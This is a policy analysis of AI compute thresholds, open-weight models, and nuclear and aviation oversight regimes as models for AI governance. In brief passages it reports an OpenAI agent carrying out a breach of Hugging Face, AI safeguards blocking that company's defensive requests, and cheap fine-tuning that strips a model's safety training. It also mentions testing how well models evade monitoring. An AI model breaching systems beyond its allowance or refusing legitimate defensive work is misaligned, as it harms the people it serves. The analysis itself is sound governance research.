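The best Chinese models lagged the best American ones on benchmark scores by about seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025. That is much less than the gap in chips, partly because Chinese developers can rent foreign computers, read published research and use distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

A CNBC report that Tao summarises said that tighter access to Nvidia chips and efforts to stop distillation could widen the gap through 2027. The forecast combines the two causes, so it doesn't show how much of the widening would come from compute. If much of it would come from stopping distillation, American companies could widen the gap by protecting their models better, without any change to export controls. But a gap of seven months, or even a year, gives little protection against a specific danger, because a model that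 can help someone build a biological weapon can still do so when a better model exists elsewhere.

### How fast compute needs are falling

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly algorithmic efficiency improves. They used 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then looked at families of models that share the same training methods but differ in compute. Within a family, a more capable model owes its advantage to extra compute, so the comparison shows how much capability extra compute buys. Any further improvement at the frontier must come from better methods. In symbols,

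*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*,

where *C* is capability, *F* is training compute, *k* is the gain from extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. They found an average *k* of 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

This estimate is shaky because *k* comes from only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama. The two older families imply about fourfold and fivefold improvements per year, while the newest implies a twentyfold improvement, a result the researchers distrust. Their full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold per year.

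Suppose that sixfold is right. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now will take

10^26 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

in two years. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, an H100 would need about 7 × 10^9 seconds for this. That is roughly 80,000 chip-days, or 1,000 chips for 80 days.

At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the cost falls from about $140 million to about $4 million. The servers' power draw falls from 38 megawatts for 30,000 chips to about 1.3 megawatts for 1,000, which would be hard to notice in an industrial district. A Chinese customer renting from a foreign data centre could finish the job in about 106 days without exceeding the American remote-access limit of about 760 H100s.

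How long the hardware lever lasts depends heavily on the rate of improvement. This table shows how many chips would be needed to reach the same capability in 96 days.

| When | Needs fall 4 times a year | Needs fall 6 times a year | Needs fall 20 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| In one year | 7,500 | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| In two years | 1,900 | 830 | 75 |
| In three years | 470 | 140 | 4 |

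A developer gets these savings only if it knows the methods, and the leading companies keep many of theirs secret. A small laboratory might therefore achieve the savings a year or more later than the table suggests. But Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of the calculation, so a laboratory that copies a stronger model could do better than the table suggests.

Anthropic has since released figures that support a fast rate. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, records how its models have improved. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his statement that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic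 thus built stronger models a year later with less than a fifth of the compute.

### What happens to legal thresholds

The EU's heavier duties start at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will drop below the EU's threshold in about 15 months.

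The American threshold is already too high to cover many of the best models. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, but only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP count as frontier models, however capable they are. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a less careful company could use the same methods and publish nothing. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

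IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had left the Hugging Face breach outside regulation. An OpenAI agent carried out the breach, and McCandlish also said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures. It is therefore unclear how he knows this, though his general point holds without the example.

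Lawmakers had good reasons to choose compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued that training compute tracks a model's capabilities and risks, and that developers would not have to measure it again each time they fine-tune the model. Developers can also estimate this compute before training begins, whereas they can test the model only afterwards.

Training compute worked best as a measure when nearly all of it went into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining once made up 90–99% of the total. Developers now also use a lot of compute to generate training data with other models and to teach models to reason. Laws often don't count some of this compute. A distilled model can therefore appear to have needed little compute, because the compute-heavy training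 went into the model it copied.

### Replacements for a compute threshold

The simplest fix is to lower the compute threshold. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. But a lower threshold also covers more small developers. To keep up with a sixfold yearly improvement in efficiency, a regulator would have to cut the threshold by a factor of 36 every two years. After two years, the law would apply to any company that could spend a few million dollars on training.

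Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules that would cover a model only if training took more than 10^25 FLOP and the developer either has over $500 million in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. The size test would spare universities and start-ups, and a company's size is harder to disguise than the compute used to train a single model. But it would also exempt a small developer that reproduces a frontier model two years later with 1,000 chips. A company that gives its models away might also earn and spend too little to be covered, even if millions of people use them.

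OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Lower loss usually means a better model. Developers would agree not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea in his reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and use tools.

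Models with similar loss can differ in capability. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss alone could also push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might bring its own safety risks.

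Anthropic proposes assessing what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models AI already does. Independent evaluators would have access to the company's internal processes. These tests measure danger much more directly than compute does, but they require the developer's cooperation. Compute remains useful for deciding which models to test. The EU already combines the two approaches by allowing the Commission to designate models below the compute threshold.

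### What still takes a very large number of chips

The leading companies are buying many more chips, even if compute needs are falling sixfold a year. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Efficiency makes each task cheaper, but the companies use the savings to train better models and serve more customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the same pattern across the industry.

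The largest models probably still take more than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called Kaplan's figures bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so its strongest models could have used more. He guessed that one of them took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that a larger model planned for 2027 would take about five times as much. The numbers are an outsider's guesses, but his reading of "most" is sound. Another reply argued that secret projects had become easier than people assumed. Both points can be true, because a follower can copy the last leading model with a much smaller cluster than the leader needs to build the next one.

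AI research also uses a great deal of compute, since researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

In this model, labour can come from people or from AI. A developer with the same labour as a rival but a tenth of its research compute would progress at 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, of the rival's speed. Millions of AI researchers would not fully make up for missing chips, because they would lack the compute to run their experiments. The exponents are assumed, and compute would matter less if AI became much better at choosing experiments. Still, a country that controls chips can slow a rival's research even when it can't prevent any particular training run. Tadepalli uses the result to argue for rules that limit research compute.

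Hardware may matter most for inference over the next few years. One copy of a model runs on a small number of chips, but a popular service needs hundreds of thousands. China had more than 700 million users of generative AI by mid-2026, according to an official estimate that Tao cites. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres held the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, nearly twice what Huawei will produce in all of 2026. A Chinese company could build a model as good as OpenAI's but lack the chips to serve as many people or run as many agents.

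The supply of chips is still growing fast, though more slowly than before. The computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, while the number of operations that the world's AI chips can perform rose 2.6 times. Newer chips are better suited to running agents, so a country without access to them falls further behind than a count of operations suggests.

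But inference is also becoming cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Someone using last year's best model for one harmful project may need very few chips. Hardware controls therefore constrain the largest companies for longer than they do a small group with a specific aim.

### Models that anyone can download

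A small group doesn't have to train a model if a developer has published the weights of one. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming computer. One with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight H100s. No export authority can keep track of such small amounts of equipment, and free software makes the models easy to run.

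Users can also remove a published model's safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples undid a model's safety training for less than $0.20. No compute threshold could catch such a small job. EU guidelines make someone who modifies a model responsible for it only if the change is significant, but the most dangerous changes may take only minutes of computing.

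This is the main reason to restrict the release of the most capable weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban customers and fix weaknesses, but it loses these abilities once it publishes the weights, and a mistake in testing becomes permanent. A government that wants to prevent misuse has to act before publication, because afterwards there is no central point of control.

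Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting model downloads can make people less safe. Most countries can't train their own frontier models. Only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and only 30 of those countries offer the processors AI needs. If countries without these resources could not download models, they would depend on a few foreign companies or turn to unsupervised suppliers. Gomes also points out that Qi and colleagues broke the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model using the fine-tuning service OpenAI sold to customers.

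Gomes's evidence for the move to unsupervised suppliers is indirect. He cites chip smuggling, which shows that people evade controls on chips but doesn't show what they would do if developers stopped publishing weights. He also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that their employees used prohibited AI tools, but those were public tools and may not have been open-weight models. The attack on the closed model is a better argument, though a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training examples and close the account. Gomes would rather build safeguards into chips, so that the chips record what they run. That would take years and wouldn't affect the chips people already own.

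Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that his team had tried to use closed American models to defend itself against OpenAI's agent. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the team used an open model from China (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Hugging Face hosts open models and has an interest in keeping them legal. American developers could fix this problem by giving trusted defenders less restricted versions of their models. But they had not done so for Hugging Face when it needed help, and the open model was available immediately.

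The strongest practical objection to a ban on publishing model weights is that the best open-weight models are Chinese. If the United States and Europe stopped their developers from publishing weights, users everywhere could still download DeepSeek's, unless China adopted the same rule.

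## Nuclear safeguards: inspection of a scarce material

A nuclear bomb still takes kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only specialised plants can make. No technical advance has reduced that requirement the way better training methods keep reducing the number of chips an AI model needs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected these materials since the early 1960s, and now does so in almost every country that has promised not to build a bomb. Its record is the best available evidence of what controlling a scarce physical input can achieve.

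### The treaty and the accounts

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into two groups. The five that tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons, but they must not help others get them and must negotiate towards disarmament. The other members, more than 180 of them, give up nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

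Safeguards begin with a declaration. The state tells the Agency what nuclear material it has and how its facilities are designed, and the operators keep accounts of everything that enters or leaves. Inspectors then weigh, sample and count, and for each period they calculate

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

The difference between recorded and measured material is rarely zero, because material sticks to pipes and measurements are imprecise. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium from spent fuel each year and can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for several bombs. Inspectors therefore also use seals that reveal tampering and cameras that record between visits.

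The Agency defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as the approximate amount from which a state could make one bomb. It tries to detect the loss of one significant quantity soon enough for other governments to act. It has less time when the material needs less work before it can be used in a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Aim to detect a loss within |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
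| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. It makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, up to about 5% of most power-station fuel and about 90% of weapons-grade uranium. Some physicists think the Agency's "significant quantities" are too high, because a skilled designer could build a weapon with less. Whatever thresholds the Agency sets will stay the same for decades.

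### From the inspectors to the Security Council

When inspectors find a breach, they report it through the Agency's director general to its Board of Governors. The Board has 35 member states: 13 hold seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and 22 are elected for two years (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). If the Board finds a state in non-compliance, it reports the state to the UN Security Council. The Agency can withdraw its own technical help, but only the Council can authorise force or order sanctions that bind every country. The Council's five permanent members, each with a veto, are the five states that the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons.

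Exporting countries also press other states to accept inspection. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Since 1992 its members have agreed to sell reactors, fuel and enrichment equipment to states not recognised as nuclear-weapon states only if those states accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. American chip export controls do not similarly require a buyer's country to accept inspection of all its chips.

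The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules are not legally binding, and in 2008 its members made an exception for India. Smugglers have also evaded the rules. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's enrichment programme, sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and some of the parts for Libya came from a factory in Malaysia.

### Iraq: nothing missing from the accounts

Iraq joined the treaty early, and in the 1980s inspectors checked its declared nuclear material about twice a year and found it all in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, the site the inspectors were visiting, in buildings they did not enter because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them.

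Inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. After Iraq's defeat, the Security Council ordered it to let inspectors go anywhere. That June a team photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Inspectors dismantled the programme within a few years, but enforcement was unusually strong only because Iraq had just lost a war. The United States invaded in 2003 even though the Agency had told the Council that March, correctly, that it had found no sign of a revival.

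The Agency's remedy was the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that adopt it also declare their uranium mines, nuclear research and centrifuge manufacturing. Inspectors can ask to see other places at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice on a site they are already visiting, and can take swabs that reveal traces of enriched uranium years later. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but the treaty does not require them to. Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the director general writes that without the protocol the Agency cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared material.

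### North Korea: caught early, and armed anyway

North Korea admitted inspectors in 1992 and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all on one occasion. Chemical analysis of the inspectors' samples suggested it had separated plutonium on several occasions, so within months the Agency knew the declaration was probably false. The Agency asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 announced it would leave the treaty.

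The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. The United States instead negotiated a freeze on plutonium production in 1994, in exchange for fuel oil and new reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and left the treaty the following month. Any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. The Council expressed concern but adopted sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

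Inspectors returned in 2007, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009 and has not let them back. It is now enlarging its enrichment plant at Yongbyon, according to Euronews' *North Korea expanding its uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). Outsiders first saw a plant there in 2010, when North Korea showed it to visiting American scientists, so detection had gaps too. But the main failure was in enforcement, because governments had about ten years' warning before North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China never let economic pressure threaten its neighbour's survival, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

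The right to leave would be even more awkward in an AI treaty, because a state could import chips for years as a member in good standing, then withdraw and keep them.

### Iran: from exposure to lost knowledge

Iran's secret programme also escaped the inspectors at first. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, exposed it in 2002, as Wasil and colleagues recount. The Agency then investigated, and in 2006 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed several rounds of sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment and much closer inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the Agency's reports showed that Iran was complying. Iran then gradually stopped complying.

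The inspectors still knew a great deal about Iran's declared uranium. Just before the war of June 2025, the Agency put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kg, of which it had verified 432.9 kg. That corresponds to

440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities,

which fits the warning by Rafael Grossi, the Agency's director general, that Iran could make as many as ten bombs if it chose to. The Agency's assessment that May had found clear evidence of past violations but none of a current secret weapons programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*.

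On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully on undeclared material. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. The Agency withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency.

Inspections partly recovered that autumn. In November 2025 Grossi told the Board that inspectors had visited many of the sites unaffected by the attacks (IAEA, 2025). Later that month the Board demanded a full account of the uranium, and the same day Iran cancelled the agreement under which inspections were resuming. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Since then the inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr power station.

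Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency no longer know where Iran's enriched uranium is. Satellite pictures have shown regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it. Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the Agency does not know its exact location. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, reports that the Agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but that by November 2026 it had gone unverified for almost a year and a half.

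On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in twenty years. France, Germany, Britain and the United States said in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that the Agency's statute had required this step since the June 2025 finding, and that the Board had postponed it to give Iran more chances. New sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China, which voted against the referral, can veto them, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Earlier UN sanctions, restored in September 2025, had not changed Iran's position. By late November Iranian legislators had drafted several bills to leave the treaty and were waiting for a decision from the country's leaders, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил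 депутат* (2026).

Iran blames the attacks for the halt in monitoring. It told the Agency that monitoring cannot resume while the American president threatens its nuclear sites, and it complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The four Western governments reply that no technical obstacle keeps the inspectors out and that Iran cannot suspend its obligations. Iran's fear is reasonable, since a list of the places where it keeps uranium would also show attackers where to strike. But the attacks cannot excuse the failures that the Board had identified beforehand.

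The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, which sanctions had never done. It also left inspectors unable to account for enough uranium for ten bombs. Rivals in AI could face the same trade-off. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a proposal called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states threaten to attack each other's AI infrastructure to deter one another from seeking dominance. A government that expected such an attack would have good reason to hide its data centres from inspectors.

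### Chips and uranium

Chips are in one respect easier to account for than uranium, because they are separate objects with their own cryptographic keys, while uranium can collect as dust in pipes. But chips give off no radiation, so a hidden one is harder to find, and they are still there after they have been misused. Uranium that a state puts into a bomb is missing at the next inspection. If a company spent four days training a forbidden model, which it could do in the largest data centre known in mid-2026, an inspector who arrived on the fifth day would find every chip in its rack. Monthly visits would therefore miss the training, and inspectors would need a continuous record of what the chips were doing. Researchers have designed schemes for keeping such a record in data centres, but nobody has run one between rival states.

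Data centres resemble enrichment plants because they turn a widely available input into something that may be dangerous. Chip factories are often compared to enrichment plants too, but they are more like workshops that make centrifuges. The Agency lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021, and it cannot say how many centrifuges Iran now has. An AI inspectorate that did not count chips as they left the factory would similarly be unable to say how many chips a country had.

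Production is easier to control for AI chips than for nuclear weapons material. An enrichment plant big enough for a weapons programme can fit inside a mountain, as Iran's did at Fordow, while nobody has hidden a leading-edge chip factory. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

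The comparison starts to fail at the threshold. The Agency could set 25 kg of uranium-235 as its "significant quantity" decades ago and train every inspector to look for it. Because the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, an AI inspectorate would have to keep lowering its own threshold for chips and watch many more buildings each year to give the same assurance.

The comparison with nuclear material fails once a model exists, because its weights can be copied. If someone steals 25 kg of uranium, the accounts show a gap, and a government can get the material back. Inspectors can also check disarmament, as the IAEA did after South Africa dismantled its six bombs. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, and no inspector could confirm that every copy was gone. Hatz notes that Sastry and colleagues, who argued for governing AI through compute, concede that releasing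 trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

Germs also copy themselves, and the treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectors. The Soviet Union breached it with a secret weapons programme, which defectors later revealed. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States later rejected a proposed verification system, partly to protect companies' commercial secrets. AI developers have at least as much to protect from a rival's inspectors.

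### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

In 2023 the UN secretary-general, the heads of OpenAI and others suggested an international agency for AI modelled on the IAEA. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that most of the works discussing such an agency stress the model's limits. Hatz still defends the comparison because it gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, shows them what has failed and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they give little support to building the agency, since researchers can learn a great deal from a comparison that shows an institution would not work.

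Belfield wants to build an International AI Agency that would set standards, monitor companies and data centres, and help poorer countries share in the benefits. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would support the agency by barring advanced chips from any state whose regulation it had not certified, which would give governments a reason to make their developers test their models.

Belfield answers three common criticisms of the idea, including that governments agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons but do not agree about AI. Belfield replies that the main powers already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing the models will produce evidence about the rest. The American executive order that Belfield counted as part of this agreement lasted only four more months, but the incidents of 2026 have given governments evidence they lacked in 2024.

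Agreement about a danger may not be enough to produce a treaty. In 1946, a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan that an international body should control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve America's lead. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study reviewed by Hatz, argue that the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop anyone else from catching up. By the same reasoning, China is unlikely to accept an AI agreement that locks in its current shortage of chips.

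Critics also object that AI is software and has no material to inspect. Belfield accepts this for the finished model but not for its training, which needs enormous amounts of equipment and power. If past trends continued, the largest training run in 2030 would take tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts. That is a strong answer for the largest models, but Belfield says the case would be much weaker if training methods improved significantly, and they have. An agency that watched only the few companies at the frontier could miss the smaller developers who follow them.

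The last criticism is that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that most assessments judge it remarkably successful, and the long record supports this. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, and more than sixty years later nine do. The Agency wasn't solely responsible, because American alliances and threats also stopped several countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, including South Korea and Taiwan. Belfield was also writing before the attacks on Iran. Even so, inspectors improved after each failure to detect a programme, but the Security Council is no better able to punish a state with a powerful ally than it was in 1993.

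### A slow start and five exemptions

The regime took decades to build. The Agency opened in 1957, twelve years after the first bomb, and its early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The treaty came into force in 1970, and the gap that Iraq exposed stayed open until 1997. Belfield expects an AI regime to grow gradually too, over years or decades. The slow pace was workable for nuclear inspectors because what they had to inspect barely changed.

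The larger difficulty for AI is that the treaty exempts the five recognised nuclear-weapon states from mandatory safeguards. All five let the Agency inspect some civilian sites, but they choose which. This arrangement makes sense for a treaty meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. An AI safety standard, however, has to apply above all to those who already have the most advanced models, and most of them are in the United States and China. An AI treaty with the same exemptions would require inspections in countries without such models but not in those two.

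The two largest nuclear powers once inspected each other under separate treaties. From the 1990s, the START agreements let American and Russian inspectors visit each other's missile bases, sometimes at short notice, as Wasil and colleagues describe. Russia stopped the visits in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Rivals can therefore accept intrusive inspections for many years, but one of them can still end the arrangement over a dispute unrelated to the weapons.

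Under a 2023 proposal that Belfield discusses, national authorities rather than international inspectors would inspect companies, and an international body would certify each country's system of regulation, as already happens in civil aviation.

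## Civil aviation: national certification backed by access to airspace

An airliner flying from Bangkok to London crosses about a dozen countries whose inspectors have probably never been aboard it. Since the 1940s, those countries have agreed to rely on the authorities that certified the aircraft and licensed its pilots, but each can close its airspace to an airline if it stops trusting those authorities.

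### Who checks what

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), known as the Chicago Convention, gives each state "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace. An airline therefore needs permission from every country that its scheduled flights enter. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum standards for aircraft, crews and airports. The state that registers an aircraft certifies that it is airworthy and licenses its crew. Other states must recognise those certificates if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's.

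A state may depart from a standard, but it must immediately tell ICAO, which then tells the other states. If an aircraft falls short of an airworthiness standard, its certificate must list the shortcomings, and the aircraft needs special permission from each country it enters. A government that opts out of a rule therefore risks other countries turning its aircraft away.

The country where an aircraft lands can search it, inspect its papers and require it to use a particular airport. The Convention does not cover military, customs or police aircraft, which may not enter another country without that country's permission.

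### Auditing the regulators

ICAO does not inspect airlines. Since 1999 it has audited the national authorities that do, and ICAO had covered 187 states by January 2025. Its auditors work through a standard set of questions about a country's laws, staff, licensing and inspections, and calculate

score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100.

The world average at the end of 2024 was 67.71%, according to ICAO (2025). ICAO also breaks the scores down by subject area and by element of oversight, such as legislation or licensing. Among the elements, countries scored lowest on resolving known safety problems (57.14%). They also scored below average on continuing surveillance and having enough qualified staff. An AI body that checked only whether a country had passed the right law would miss the tasks that aviation regulators find hardest.

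Every audit question counts equally, so a state can score well despite a serious failure. ICAO therefore issues a "significant safety concern" when a state lets an airline or airport keep an approval without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk. Nine such concerns were unresolved at the end of 2024, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

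Governments were slow to let the public see their safety audit results. By the end of 2006, only 87 of 189 member states had agreed to let ICAO publish excerpts, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2007), a nonprofit that promotes air safety. A year and a half later, each state could still choose whether to post a one-page chart or the full report, though officials from other states could read the confidential version (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008). Anyone can now look up a country's score in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*. But governments can still delay audits, and between 2022 and 2024 they had ten safety audits and related activities postponed, often at short notice.

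### Where the force comes from

ICAO is "not a global regulator" and cannot close a country's airspace or shut down a route, as UNRIC's *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* explains. The Convention's dispute settlement procedure does allow two penalties, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Members can suspend a defaulting state's vote, and they must refuse their airspace to an airline that defies a final ruling.

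These powers were of little use in May 2021, when Belarus forced a Ryanair flight to land in Minsk and arrested a journalist on board. Global Issues' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* (2021) noted that ICAO could not impose sanctions on Belarus. The EU closed its airspace to Belarusian airlines within two weeks.

The United States applies pressure more routinely. Since 1992 its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated the regulators of countries whose airlines fly to the United States or want to. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* describes the procedure. A small team, including an aviation lawyer, usually spends a week with the foreign regulator and checks eight elements of its work against ICAO's standards. If the regulator fails on any of them, the FAA holds final talks so it can propose corrections. The FAA puts a country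 that still falls short in Category 2 and publishes the rating.

Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing American services but cannot start new ones or begin codesharing, in which airlines sell seats on each other's flights. The rating applies to every airline in the country, even the careful ones, so they all have a reason to press their government for reform.

Freezing services is much milder than banning them, so the FAA can more easily do it to a friendly country. Costa Rica had held the top rating, Category 1, since 1996 but lost it after an assessment in October 2018 and talks the following February, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. It was back in Category 1 by April 2025, when Bangladesh and a group of Eastern Caribbean states were in Category 2 (FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025)).

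A freeze can still hurt airlines when a market is growing. The FAA downgraded Mexico from Category 1 in May 2021, just as travel was recovering from the pandemic. Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States or put newly delivered aircraft on existing ones, and Delta had to stop selling seats under its own name on Aeromexico's flights. US airlines could still expand. Mexico amended its aviation law in 2023 and regained Category 1 that September.

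The EU goes further and bans airlines. It first published its list of banned airlines in 2006. In June 2025 the list included 169 airlines, most of them banned because the European Commission did not trust the authority that had certified them.

### Thailand's ten years

An ICAO audit in January 2015 found that Thailand's aviation department had not properly checked airlines before certifying them. The department had too few qualified inspectors for an industry that had grown quickly with the spread of low-cost airlines.

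In March, before the public knew the details, Japan and South Korea stopped approving new flights by Thai airlines. NokScoot, a new low-cost airline with large aircraft and plans to fly to both countries, had to look for other routes. Tour companies lost charter flights they had already sold. ICAO gave Thailand about three months to correct the problem and published its safety concern on 18 June.

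The FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 on 1 December 2015. The downgrade had little immediate effect on airlines, because Thai Airways had ended its last American route that October. The EU examined Thailand around the same time and decided not to ban any of its airlines. Most of the commercial pressure therefore came from Thailand's neighbours, which were important markets for its airlines.

The military government used emergency powers to speed up the reforms. It replaced the old department with a new civil aviation authority, hired British specialists and required the airlines to recertify. On 1 September 2017 the new authority stopped 12 airlines from flying abroad because they had not yet passed. ICAO lifted its concern the following month. Thailand did not regain its American Category 1 rating until April 2025, almost ten years after losing it.

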